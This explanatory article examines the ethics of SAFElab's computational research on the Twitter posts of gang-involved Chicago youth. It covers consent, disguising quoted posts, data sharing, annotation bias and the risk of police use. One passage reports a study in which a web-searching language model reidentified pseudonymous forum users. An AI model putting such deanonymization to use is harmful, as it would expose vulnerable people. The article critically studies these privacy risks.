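# Desmond Upton Patton on the ethics of computational research into violence and vulnerable young people

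## The Chicago Twitter study and the origin of Patton's ethical rules

Desmond Upton Patton is a social work scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how young people in violent neighbourhoods use social media. From 2016 on, he and a group of computer scientists built programs to flag aggression (threats, insults, talk of violence) and loss (grief, death, the jailing of friends) in the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. The work raised questions about who may collect such posts, who is fit to interpret them and who gets to see the results, which the usual US review of research on people left open. Patton never set out his answers in one place. They appear in his lab's guidelines, the ethics sections of technical papers, a 2020 conference paper and later interviews, and other people wrote a good part of them.

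### From interviews to Twitter

Patton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a master's degree in social work from Michigan, a 2012 doctorate from the University of Chicago, and posts at Michigan until 2015, then Columbia, then Pennsylvania from 2022. For his dissertation, he interviewed high-school students on Chicago's West Side about how they got through the violence around them. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Social work meets social media*, they told him that Twitter helped them spot brewing conflicts and stay away from them. Patton told the podcast host Jonathan Singer (2018) that young men from the same study had also pointed him to a quarrel between two rappers on Twitter. One rapper named a place to meet, and within three hours, by Patton's account, a rapper was dead there.

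The quarrel led to a conceptual paper, *Internet Banging* (Patton, Eschmann and Butler, 2013), which gave that name to gang affiliates' use of social media to trade insults or make threats that end in homicide or injury. Patton has since said that the team made mistakes in how it labelled what it was studying. As he explained it to Singer, the mechanism depends on the audience. Someone mocks a dead member of a rival gang, and the rivals answer while thousands of people watch. A person who has made a threat in front of them then has to carry it out or look like an easy target.

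SAFElab, the research group Patton founded at Columbia's School of Social Work and now leads with Aviv Landau, developed around this work. Its partners at Columbia included Kathleen McKeown and Owen Rambow, who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The lab has since turned to studying mourning in its own right. Easterly's *First-of-Its-Kind Study Analyzes Digital Mourning Practices of Gang-Affiliated Youth* describes a study of how young people memorialise the dead with photos and emojis.

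### Gakirah Barnes and the datasets

Gakirah Barnes was 17 when she died in a shooting in Chicago on April 11, 2014. She called herself a gang member, and press coverage of her death focused on her guns. She had posted more than 27,000 tweets since December 2011 from an account she named in memory of a dead friend. Patton searched them for key words that would explain her threats, but he told Singer he concluded that he had been asking the wrong question. Much of what he found expressed pain. She would post about her grief, rivals would taunt her for it, and angry posts would follow.

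For *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016) used a commercial tracking service to capture 10,000 tweets by her, to her or about her, and read 800 of them closely. Those 800 date from the day Chicago police allegedly killed a friend of hers to the week after her own death. The team hired two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence, who wrote down what each post meant, its tone and their first reaction to it. Two social work students then labelled every post.

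Researchers call this labelling annotation, and a classifier needs it for training. Programmers give the classifier annotated posts, have it predict each label, and adjust its internal weights when the prediction is wrong, until it can sort new posts. Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues built the partnership's first classifier this way and described it in *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (2016). Such a classifier learns what counts as aggression from its annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones.

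Two years later, the team used far more material in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). They started with the 14 accounts that Barnes communicated with most and followed their contacts outward to reach 214 users. Sociologists call this method snowball sampling and use it to reach people who are hard to recruit. The team added the 65 of Barnes's followers who scored highest on a measure from a Brookings Institution census of ISIS supporters on Twitter. They then scraped about one million unlabelled posts from these 279 people. The program learned the local meanings of slang from these posts by recording which words appeared near each other and turning each word into a list of 300 numbers. Word lists from general Twitter and one from African American English at large did worse. The labelled data was a separate set of 4,936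 posts by Barnes, her top contacts and other users of the same demographic.

Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) analyzed images as well as text in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*. In February 2017 they scraped tweets from a list of 200 users, excluded retweets and posts without an image, and kept at most 20 posts per person. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018) used another selection to test Patton's reading of Barnes statistically.

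| Study | Posts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Patton and colleagues, 2016 | 800 read closely, out of 10,000 captured | Barnes and her most frequent contacts |
| Patton and colleagues, March 2018 | 2,256 labelled | 235 |
| Blandfort and colleagues, 2018 | 1,851 labelled, all with images | 173 |
| Chang and colleagues, 2018 | 4,936 labelled; about one million unlabelled | 279 for the unlabelled posts |

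Chang and colleagues call the tweets they collected a representative sample of how young people talk on Twitter in Chicago neighbourhoods with a lot of gang activity. That is hard to accept, because the whole sample traces back to one girl.

 

A person could be included in the study for having talked to one of Barnes's contacts, or merely for having followed Barnes. Most of what these users wrote had nothing to do with violence. Of the 4,936 labelled posts, 329 are labelled aggression and 734 loss. The rest are about friends, relationships, drugs and ordinary life. Patton told Singer of a similar result from Detroit, where about 4 per cent of eight million posts from gang-involved users concerned crime or violence.

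### The two days between loss and aggression

The software was meant for violence outreach workers, who try to calm disputes before anyone shoots. Some already search social media by hand for signs of trouble, and Chang and colleagues proposed a tool to filter out the irrelevant posts. Such a tool can help prevent violence only if outreach workers have time to step in between the grief and the retaliation. The March 2018 paper looked for that interval.

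Patton and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they took each user's consecutive tweets within 24 hours and counted how often each label followed itself and each of the others. They averaged the counts across users, then shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times to see how often a random order gave a higher figure. Aggression followed aggression, and loss followed loss, more often than in any of the shuffles. For aggression following loss, the step that the whole idea depends on, 217 of the 1,000 shuffles gave a higher figure (p = 0.217), which is no evidence of a link.

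The link comes from the second test, a regression on daily counts. Write A for a user's aggressive tweets on day t and L for that user's loss tweets on earlier days. The model is then roughly

log E[A(t)] = b + β₁L(t−1) + β₂L(t−2) + β₃L(t−3) + β₄L(t−4)

where b differs from user to user, since some people post more aggression than others to begin with. A loss tweet went with 13 per cent more aggressive tweets the next day (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 23) and 21 per cent more on the second day (12 to 30). From the third day on, the effect was gone.

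This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the headline result implies. Only 25 of the 235 users ever moved from a loss tweet to an aggressive one. The model accounts for some users being more aggressive than others, but not for events that affect a user for a short time. A killing, for example, can bring on both the mourning and the threats, without the first causing the second. Chang and colleagues point out that their classifier also worked best when it looked back two days for a user's emotional state, but two days was the shortest period they tried, and their data came from the same network. Most importantly, the study measured aggression only in tweets. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, which repeats the 13 and 21 per cent figures, notes that no research had yet established how aggressive posts relate to violence offline. The finding is a decent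 reason to offer a grieving teenager counselling quickly, as the paper recommends, but no reason to treat a mourning post as a warning of a crime.

### Safety and surveillance

An outreach worker and a police gang unit could both want this software to give them a short list of accounts that have turned threatening today. *Contextual Analysis of Social Media*, which Patton and four co-authors presented in 2020 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, points out that Black families want tools that keep their children safe, but that the same tools can extend the policing of those children. Greater accuracy doesn't resolve this conflict. Chang and colleagues improved their classifier by having it read up to 90 days of a user's history and model who interacts with whom, which would also be useful to a gang unit.

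In 2016, Patton and colleagues intended to give their tools to "government and community organizations". The team's position had shifted by 2018, when Chang and colleagues listed increased police involvement among the risks and left violence prevention organisations to decide if and when to call the police. Patton told University of Chicago Magazine that the software could not predict crime and was not meant to, and he later came to doubt the whole idea of predicting violence from social media.

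DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the 2018 classifier. In the March 2018 paper, Patton declared DARPA funding, consulting for Social Sentinel, a company that sold social media monitoring to schools, and paid service on the scientific advisory board of Cure Violence, an outreach organisation. He therefore had ties to both surveillance and outreach. These ties show why a promise of good intentions would not have been enough, though they don't show that anyone misused the data.

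### Why the lab wrote its own rules

In the United States, a university committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people before it begins. The federal rules mainly cover research that involves direct contact with people or private information about them. Studying public tweets involves neither, so boards often declare studies of public posts exempt, which lets researchers proceed without consent forms or full review. Columbia's board granted this exemption for the data that Chang and colleagues used. SAFElab's *Ethics*, the lab's guidelines, requires IRB approval for every study but acknowledges that, because of the exemption, "we must find other ways of accountability".

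The exemption depends on whether a post was public when the researcher found it, but most of the danger here arises later, when someone gathers a teenager's posts, links them to a network and labels some of them as aggression. Hiding names gives only partial protection. Shilton (2021), in *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, observes that such research frequently identifies groups and communities even when it anonymises individuals, and that the attention can harm those groups. The Chicago papers name Barnes and explain how the team traced her contacts. A stricter ethics committee might not have settled the matter either. Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018), in *From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"*, found that members of British ethics committees differed widely over consent and risk in social media studies.

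The lab wrote its guidelines after a workshop in August 2017, at a conference on digital mental health in London. William Frey, a researcher at SAFElab, asked 20 participants to interpret three sets of Chicago posts. Much of the discussion was about police using such posts to indict young people, and participants often blamed the young people for posting them. Patton published the guidelines on the website Medium in April 2018. It is not clear whether the workshop prompted them, because Patton was already worried about misreading posts. He had once taken some for threats until young Chicagoans laughed and told him they were rap lyrics. In January 2017, he warned Singer that such errors lead to more policing of young people of colour.

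Either way, the rules came after the team had collected much of its data. It had worked with Barnes's tweets since at least 2016 and had scraped the image posts in February 2017. The March 2018 paper still said that its data would go into a public repository, but by that summer Blandfort and colleagues were refusing to release theirs. The guidelines cover transparency and the collection, analysis, sharing and publication of data, and are presented as a first step.

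The other documents have many authors. Frey led *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2020), written with Patton, Michael Gaskell and Kyle McGregor, which makes the case for hiring formerly gang-involved young people as domain experts. Serina Chang is the first of nine authors on the 2018 classifier paper, and Philipp Blandfort is the first of twelve on the image paper. Both papers have ethics sections. Patton is first author of a 2019 paper comparing domain experts' and students' labels, written with Blandfort, Frey, Gaskell and Svebor Karaman. He is also first author of the AIES paper, written with Frey, McGregor, Fei-Tzin Lee and McKeown. Ruiqi Zhong led a paper on detecting bias in the classifier, with Patton and McKeown among the co-authors.

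Frey co-wrote all of these papers except Zhong's. He also wrote the discussion section of the March 2018 paper, including the proposal to use the two days for grief counselling. Patton conceived that study, and Kevin Li ran the analysis. Patton speaks for himself alone only in the interviews.

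## Consent, altered posts and control of the data

The social workers behind the 2018 image study asked the Twitter users for informed consent. Blandfort and colleagues report that the users did not respond, and the team used the posts anyway. The paper's ethics section does not include the number of users approached or a description of the request.

SAFElab now describes individual consent as hard to obtain from this population and "unreasonable to expect". On its ethics page, the lab says it is still working on two substitutes, consent from the community and consent from family members, but it doesn't define either.

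### What silence means

A Chicago teenager might have ignored the request for consent for reasons unrelated to the study, but that silence still didn't count as consent. A stranger asking about gang-related posts could easily have been a police officer, and some owners had probably abandoned their accounts.

*Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (Reagle, 2022) describes an older dispute over consent to use public posts. Sharf, who studied an email list on breast cancer, held that researchers should contact people who post public messages and should not presume consent when they fail to reply. Rodham and Gavin called this unnecessarily extreme, because people who post on an open forum intend the public to read their messages. The Chicago team asked for consent, heard nothing and carried on. This fits neither position, since Sharf's would have required the team to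 drop everyone who stayed silent, and Rodham and Gavin's would not have required it to ask.

Rodham and Gavin's argument is stronger for Chicago Twitter than for a health forum, because the taunts Patton studied get their force from a large audience, and someone who writes for that audience can hardly expect privacy. In *Privacy in Public*, Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya respond to this kind of argument by saying that a post reaches people its writer didn't have in mind, and that its exact words survive without their context. They add that people who accept that a single tweet is public may not know what a researcher can infer from all their tweets together. This second point applies directly to the Chicago work, in which researchers added the label "aggression" to what a teenager had posted.

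In a survey of Twitter users that Reagle cites, few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers depended heavily on who was doing the research and what it was about. The respondents came from a website that pays people for small online tasks, so the survey is weak evidence about gang-involved teenagers. But these teenagers have more to fear from exposure, so they seem unlikely to object less.

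### Community and family consent

For online research with marginalised young people, Inwood and Onyewuenyi (2025), in *Ethical guidelines for program and research implementation with socially marginalized youth*, recommend obtaining parents' consent in addition to the young people's own agreement. In SAFElab's version, a parent's consent would have to replace the young person's. To ask a mother, the researchers would first have to identify the account's owner, and then tell her that her child is in a study of gang violence. Deidentification is meant to prevent that kind of discovery. A Twitter account also doesn't reliably show whether its owner is 15 or 25, and a parent has no authority to consent for a healthy adult.

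The case for community consent is stronger. SAFElab describes an advisory board that meets monthly and is made up of experts, violence prevention workers and community members, including formerly gang-involved young people. Blandfort and colleagues consulted Chicago domain experts about labels and about how to publish. Such people can judge whether a study is worth doing and warn of harms that university researchers wouldn't foresee. It is much less clear that they can consent on behalf of a stranger, who may belong to a rival gang. Frey and colleagues, who worked with two young men as experts, acknowledge that two people may not represent all of the community's views. Consultation is also consent only if the people consulted can refuse, and SAFElab does not say on its page that the board can stop a study.

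The team might have had more success asking through people the users knew. Inwood and Onyewuenyi describe a case in which researchers want to recruit from a public Facebook group for adoptees who had been in foster care. They recommend going to a support group meeting in person first and messaging people online only if that fails. Blandfort and colleagues had drawn up their list of users with community social workers, so someone the users trusted may have been able to contact some of them.

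### Accounts that go private

SAFElab removes posts and users from its data when an account goes private or the platform removes or suspends it. Blandfort and colleagues left out users who were private at the start or became private during the analysis. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya regard going private, or deleting a post, as "a kind of implied opt-out". When they tried to reopen 4,200 tweets sampled from a collection about the 2020 US presidential election, 54 per cent were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22 per cent, 20 per cent came from accounts that Twitter had suspended, and about 4 per cent came from accounts that had gone private or been deactivated.

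People probably delete more posts when arguing about an election than in ordinary talk, so these figures don't carry over to Chicago. But they suggest that checking only for private accounts would miss most of the people who withdrew something they had posted.

Removing a post from the dataset is a useful protection but a poor substitute for consent, because people can only opt out of a study they know about. Leaving an account public doesn't mean agreeing to research, and people may lock one for unrelated reasons, such as avoiding a rival or a parent. Removal also has no effect on a classifier already trained on the post unless someone retrains it.

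### Usernames and reworded text

The lab's first rule for publishing text is that it is "no longer using usernames", which implies that it once did. Chang and colleagues replace usernames in their examples with the word USER. This does little to hide the writer's identity if the rest of the post is unchanged. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, reviewed medical articles from 2015 and 2016 that analysed tweets. Seventy-two per cent of the articles quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quoted words led to the person who wrote them 84 per cent of the time.

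The second rule is therefore to alter the text until a search no longer leads back to the original. An invented post about school athletics shows the drawback of doing this.

| Step | Text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented original | coach ray got us running hills in the rain again 😭 somebody come save me #lincolntrack | Nothing |
| Remove the name and hashtag | coach got us running hills in the rain again 😭 somebody come save me | The team, and the writer's loyalty to it |
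| Change a few small words | our coach has us running hills in the rain again 😭 somebody please save me | Some of the writer's way of talking |
| Replace the distinctive words | Practice was outside in bad weather and I need rescuing | The joke; the ending could now be a real plea for help |
| Summarise | A student complains about sports practice | Everything a reader could use to check a label |

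Reagle's study gives an idea of how far down this table a researcher has to go to keep posts from being traced. Reagle searched for phrases of more than ten words from 22 research reports about Reddit, using Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, which draws on an outside archive. Three of the reports had verbatim quotations, and 19 had quotations that their authors claimed to have reworded. Reagle traced sources from all three verbatim reports and 11 of the 19 reworded ones, including some posts that users had since deleted from Reddit.

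Small edits often failed to hide the source of a post. One team had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another had changed little except punctuation. Reagle found none of the eight sources in a report whose author had searched for each disguised phrase and kept rewriting it until nothing came up. Sources were also harder to find in a large pool of posts than when a report covered a single forum in a single year.

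By that standard, the Chicago posts are at risk of being traced. The papers give the city, the network and the person at its centre, and in some cases the month of collection. Reagle's tests used Reddit, so they don't establish that anyone could trace the Chicago examples. But when Chang and colleagues and Blandfort and colleagues describe altering their posts, neither team mentions testing whether the originals could still be found. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* advises researchers to search for their own disguised phrases and to keep a spreadsheet of each phrase, its source and its disguise. For the Chicago posts, such a spreadsheet would make the users identifiable and would need as much protection as the raw data.

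The details that make a post easy to find are often the ones that give it meaning. Frey and colleagues list what their domain experts could recognise and outsiders could not, including slang, emojis, song lyrics, local landmarks and the names of people recently killed. If a researcher rewords a lyric, readers can no longer tell that it is a lyric and may mistake it for a threat, which is one of the errors the experts were there to prevent.

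Explaining a reworded post can also restore identifying details that the rewording removed. In one example, Frey and colleagues explain that the writer is insulting a dead rival, whom the writer has allegedly killed, while mourning a friend shot by Chicago police. They give a nickname for each of the dead, though these may be substitutes, since the article's tweets are deidentified apart from those by Barnes. Someone who knew the neighbourhood might still recognise the two deaths, and the passage attributes a killing to the person who wrote the post.

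### Reidentification by language models

Rewording a post hides it best from search engines that look for matching words. Newer systems turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for similar lists, so synonyms give less protection. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) describes software that replaces several words in a sentence at once to make its source harder to find. The paper tests the software on one of the newer systems, Dense Passage Retriever, rather than on Google, which limits automated access. A paraphrase is useful to a reader if it keeps the original meaning, but keeping the meaning also helps this kind of system find the source.

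Language models can also identify people from their collected posts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. The model identified 226 of the 338, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

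The researchers also tried the method on partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. By their own judgement, the model correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and misidentified two. This test is closer to the Chicago case because Anthropic had already tried to protect the people involved.

Neither experiment tested a single reworded post of the kind that appears in a Chicago paper. Lermen and colleagues also point out that Hacker News users with LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most people. A teenager may have no professional profile to match. The results matter more for the underlying data than for reworded posts. The 90-day histories that Chang and colleagues' classifier read may reveal who wrote them even with every name removed. A skilled investigator could already use the same clues, but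 the model makes it easy to try them on everyone.

### Photographs

SAFElab's rules for images are stricter. The lab shows no faces and no pictures from its data in published work. It instead uses similar Creative Commons images, which photographers have licensed for reuse. Blandfort and colleagues illustrated their paper with such photographs from Flickr and stated that the example tweets were not real.

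A substitute photograph can leave out the detail that matters. While preparing the labels, the team's computer scientists were puzzled by pictures of people holding handguns by an extended ammunition clip, until their colleagues explained that the clip was a status symbol. Readers can't learn this from a stock photograph of a handgun. A substitute may also expose someone else. One of the borrowed photographs shows a neck tattoo and has a title that mentions gangs in Trinidad. The photographer's licence covers only copyright, so it doesn't establish whether the person with the tattoo agreed to illustrate a paper on gang violence in Chicago.

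For peer review, the lab provides a password-protected page of anonymised posts and images. Reviewers can therefore see something closer to the real material, but later readers have to trust the reviewers. Readers lose the most when the images are themselves the subject of the research. For example, a stock image can't replace a photograph of a particular dead friend in research on digital mourning, such as the lab's 2024 study by Nathan Aguilar and colleagues, listed in SAFElab's *Publications*.

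### Barnes and the treatment of the dead

Frey and colleagues deidentified every tweet in their article except those by Gakirah Barnes. Their note doesn't explain the exception, but it was probably made because newspapers had already published her name and because she was dead and could not be arrested. But she was a minor who never agreed to be studied, and she has friends and relatives who are still alive.

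Naming her also weakens the protection of everyone else. The team found her top contacts by counting mentions and replies, and anyone who can view her account, or an archive of it, can do much the same. They would then have a short list of people who could have written a reworded post by one of those contacts.

The title of an earlier article by Patton, Leonard and colleagues (2016) raises a related problem. The article studied posts by Barnes and her frequent contacts after police shot a friend of hers. Its subtitle is *Twitter tensions between gang-involved youth and police in Chicago*, but its main title, in quotation marks, appears to be one of the posts and concerns revenge for something the police did. The later exception would cover the post if Barnes wrote it, but if one of her contacts did, the most searchable words in the article belong to a person who may still be alive. The title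 appeared two years before the lab published its guidelines, and later rules cannot change the databases and reference lists that now include it.

### Who gets the data

Blandfort and colleagues offered only the features extracted from the tweets, which are the measurements a classifier uses. Other researchers can train a model on these without reading anyone's tweets, but they can't check whether a label was right.

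How much privacy this gives depends on the form of the release, which the paper's ethics section does not specify. The features include single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For the invented post above, the pairs would include "coach ray", "ray got", "got us" and "us running", and anyone could join them to recover most of the sentence. Recovering it would be much harder if the release replaced the words with numbers and withheld the key.

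Chang and colleagues offer tweet IDs to researchers who sign a memorandum of understanding, in which they state how they will use the data and agree to the team's ethical guidelines. A tweet ID is the number Twitter gives to each post. While a post is still public, anyone with its ID can find the full text, the date and the account, even though the number itself looks anonymous. If the IDs came with the team's labels, whoever held the list could also see which people had written something labelled "aggressive".

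Sharing post IDs instead of copies of the text gives users some control over later access, because an ID stops working for new recipients when the user deletes the post or locks the account. Deleting or locking doesn't affect copies that someone has already made. The only safeguard for those is the MOU, which binds only the people who sign it and depends on somebody noticing if they break it.

The lab's documents conflict on who can access the data. Frey and colleagues offered data through an application and an MOU, as Chang and colleagues did, but SAFElab's ethics page states that no one outside the research team has access. Both could be true if nobody ever completed an application. Inwood and Onyewuenyi recommend asking participants separately about data sharing, so that they can join a study and still refuse to have their data passed on, but the Chicago users had no choice about joining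 or sharing.

The team's internal controls on the data seem to have tightened over time. Frey and colleagues' domain experts first worked remotely in a password-protected spreadsheet. The lab later built VATAS, an annotation system that a team can keep on its own secure server, though it also exports data as an ordinary file that anyone with access could copy. Blandfort and colleagues rejected crowdsourcing websites for annotation, partly because of the privacy risks.

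SAFElab says on its ethics page that it is only "considering" a memorandum of understanding in which annotators promise not to share the data. Patton and his co-authors report in their 2020 AIES paper that they use encryption and require annotators to sign an agreement. They call the agreement an EAA but don't expand the abbreviation, so readers can't tell what annotators promise.

### Use of the rules by other researchers

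At least one other team has adopted similar rules. Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023), in *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, built a classifier to find people affected by gang violence who might need counselling or other help. Their review board had also exempted public tweets, so they wrote their own ethics statement. They anonymise tweets and make them unsearchable unless the author is dead, and they have not shared their data outside the team. They also chose people without known criminal records, so that nobody could treat the classifier's predictions as a sign of criminality. This offers limited protection, since a police officer could misuse a list of names whether or not the people on it had criminal records.

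Murthy and colleagues' method also confirms that naming the dead can lead researchers to people connected to them. They started from Barnes and Lamanta Reese, another Chicago teenager killed in gang violence, picked out the people who appeared most often on the two teenagers' profiles, and collected those people's recent tweets. For Barnes, they used 819 posts that social workers had already labelled, and their footnote for these posts points to Columbia's online repository. The early Chicago data therefore seem to have been shared more widely than the lab's present rules would allow.

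Researchers in the wider field still rarely disguise the posts they quote. Reagle cites a review of 727 Reddit studies, of which 28.5 per cent quoted users directly and 2.5 per cent reported paraphrasing them.

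## Labels, accuracy and use by the police

Secure storage does not protect young people whose posts are mislabeled. To reduce such mistakes, SAFElab developed Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM), a procedure in which annotators research the background of a post before labeling it as aggression, loss or something else.

### Song lyrics and the five steps of CASM

Frey and colleagues describe a post whose writer denies killing someone's friend and denies even knowing the person. It reads like an answer to an accusation of murder. The team's domain experts recognised it as lines from a song by a Chicago rapper. A social work student who didn't know the song would take the post through five steps:

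1. Write down a first interpretation without looking anything up. Here it might be that the writer is in a feud over a killing. Having this on record exposes the student's assumptions.
2. Research unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags online. Searching for the phrase may bring up the song.
3. Look at the writer, the people the writer talks to, any offline event behind the post, how far it has spread and how others have replied.
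4. Compare the first interpretation with the new one and record the evidence for any change.
5. Assign the label, which here would presumably be "other".

The third step still matters after the student has found the song, because somebody could post its lyrics at a rival the day after a shooting. Frey and colleagues discount lyrics only when nothing else suggests a conflict.

Two students label every post. If they disagree, a domain expert or a specialist at SAFElab chooses between their labels. Frey and colleagues accept that a post may have no single right interpretation, but a classifier needs one label per post. The team collapsed its original 26 themes into three labels. According to Chang and colleagues, one of these, aggression, also included bragging, hypervigilance and challenges to authority. A post by a frightened teenager watching for trouble can therefore get the same label as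 a threat to shoot somebody. CASM can't correct this, because even an annotator who understands the post perfectly has to choose from the same three labels.

CASM reduces misreadings, but it also requires closer observation of people who never consented to it. In the 2020 AIES paper, annotators check the writer's profile and last twenty posts, along with contacts and offline events. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues report that students in training also spend a week observing twenty users' profiles, photos and videos. The students agree to work in private, leave out private accounts and keep their field notes apart from identifying information. These rules guard against leaks, but neither the users nor the friends whose replies the students read know that anyone is watching.

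### What the classifiers get right and wrong

The AIES paper tested whether the extra work improves a classifier. The team trained one support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between classes, on CASM labels and another on keyword labels. The CASM version had a macro F1 of 64.26 and the keyword version 52.00. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

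Keywords are easy to improve on. One list, which Murthy and colleagues used as a baseline for their own classifier, puts "play" and "heat" under aggression, "day" and "why" under loss, and "blood" under both. The AIES test also favoured CASM because the test posts had CASM labels. A classifier trained on CASM labels could score higher by learning the annotators' habits, even if the annotators had misunderstood the posts. The two training sets also contained different tweets, which may explain some of the gap. A better experiment would label the same tweets with both methods and have people from the neighbourhood label the test posts independently.

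For aggression, the CASM version had a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 27.59 per cent, meaning that half the posts it flagged were aggressive and it missed nearly three-quarters of the aggressive posts. The recall figure may be based on very few examples, since finding eight of 29 aggressive posts would give the same percentage.

Chang and colleagues' neural network found more of the aggression but was wrong more often when it flagged something. Its precision was 38.3 per cent and its recall 46.4 per cent. Applied to the 4,936 labelled posts, of which 329 are aggressive, these rates give:

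- found: 0.464 × 329 ≈ 153
- missed: 329 − 153 = 176
- flagged in total: 153 ÷ 0.383 ≈ 399
- wrongly flagged: 399 − 153 = 246

About six flags in ten are wrong. This is still much better than picking posts at random, which would be right about 7 per cent of the time. But the share of flags that are right depends on how common aggression is. The 246 wrong flags are 5.3 per cent of the posts that aren't aggressive. If the error rates stayed the same in a batch of 10,000 posts with 100 aggressive ones, the classifier would find 46 of these and wrongly flag about 529 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

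Without the users' histories and interactions, precision was 35.7 per cent and recall 41.1 per cent, which by the same arithmetic means about 135 aggressive posts found and 244 wrong flags. Adding up to 90 days of history and a record of who talks to whom caught 17 or 18 more aggressive posts and left the number of wrong flags almost unchanged. The gain is statistically significant but small for surveillance that covers up to three months of everyone's posts.

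These scores also don't show how the classifier reaches its answers. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, masked each word of a flagged tweet in turn and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. Swear words and "dead" had a large effect, as expected, but so did "a" and "on". The word "on" occurred 51 times in flagged tweets and was among the two most influential words 24 of those times. The researchers then inserted "on" into 800 tweets where it sounded natural, and the classifier's label changed from non-aggressive to aggressive for about 5 per cent of them.

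To correct this, experts highlighted the words that made each tweet aggressive, and the team trained a new classifier to give those words the most weight. It relied far less on irrelevant words, but its F1 score was only slightly higher, so comparing the two classifiers by F1 would have shown little of this improvement.

Zhong and colleagues' experts also disputed 39 of the 329 aggression labels, even though pairs of annotators in Chang and colleagues' data had agreed almost perfectly on aggression, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94 out of 1. Annotators with the same training can agree on a wrong label. In 55 cases, the label came from context, and nothing in the tweet's words supported it. That context is now often impossible to check, in many cases because of Twitter's access rules.

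### African American English

Many of the Chicago posts are in African American English, a dialect that common language software handles badly. Patton (2022), in *Examining Violence and Black Grief on Social Media*, recalls that existing tools kept marking a racial slur as aggressive when young Black people used it among themselves. Murthy and colleagues cite similar failures in software that identifies a tweet's language or its parts of speech. They conclude from their own classifier that researchers need to better understand how a tweet's language affects a model's performance and leads it to discriminate between groups.

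Training on African American English in general didn't solve the problem in Chicago. Chang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 for aggression of 27.3 with word meanings learned from tweets in that dialect, 29.3 when it started from random numbers, and 37.9 with meanings learned from the Chicago posts. The slang is evidently very local, so a tool that works for one set of gangs may fail a few miles away. These systems are older than the large language models that a police department would probably use today, and their error rates don't apply to the newer models.

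### Domain experts flagged more aggression than students

Frey and colleagues argue that involving young people with experience of gangs reduces bias in computer systems. The song lyrics are a good example, because local knowledge showed that the writer was not making a threat. The 2019 annotator study by Patton and colleagues is a problem for that argument. Two Black domain experts from Chicago (a community member and an outreach worker) and two social work students (one Black, one white) labelled the 1,851 image posts. The team gave the experts no definition of aggression because it wanted to learn theirs.

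| Share of posts labelled | Students | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression, each person | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Aggression, combined | 6.7% | 23.6% |
| Loss, combined | 18.0% | 19.9% |
| Substance use, combined | 12.6% | 15.5% |

The experts and students largely agreed about loss and substance use. In about 95 per cent of their disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't. Many of these posts showed hand gestures. The experts could tell a gesture of allegiance to a gang from one that insults it, but a gesture made no significant difference to whether the students labelled a post as aggressive. Adding more students would probably not have revealed what they were missing.

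Patton and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the consequences of a mistake. For a domain expert, overlooking a threat could mean the death of someone they know. The students may have been cautious because they didn't want to add to stereotypes about Black communities. The experts also admitted to choosing some labels by accident, and they finished the whole set in about 48 hours on average. The researchers interviewed them about 60 tweets, roughly a tenth of the disagreements, which isn't enough to tell whether the differences came from knowledge, caution or haste.

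The study had only two people in each group, so it can't show how Chicago residents or social work students label posts in general. Its confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of posts but not of annotators, and the two experts differed from each other by seven percentage points. Still, the gap between the groups is large enough to matter, because a classifier trained on these experts' labels would flag more young people than one trained on the students'. Some of the extra flags would be correct, and an outreach worker might use them to save a life, but the same flags would give a police gang unit more suspects. Community labelling is valuable because it makes the labels better informed, but it can't be relied on to reduce criminalisation.

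In the study, a simple model trained on about 50 examples could also predict from the contents of an image where the two groups would disagree, with an F1 of around 0.55 against a baseline of 0.25. A lab could use these predictions to send domain experts the posts that students are likely to misread.

### Why a more accurate system may do more harm

The AIES paper argues that a more accurate system may do more harm than a less accurate one. Mistakes do cause much of the harm. In *Meet Them Where They Are*, Patton, Mathiyazhagan and Landau (2021) warn that systems that wrongly label young people's posts as violent can create "digital pathways to incarceration". In the Chicago data, a perfect classifier would remove all 246 wrong flags.

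But it would also flag all 329 aggressive posts instead of 153, including insults and boasts by young people who may never have intended to hurt anyone. Better results also make a system more attractive to police and harder to challenge in court. Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 94.6 per cent of police agencies used social media in some way, and they report that New York police watched children as young as ten online.

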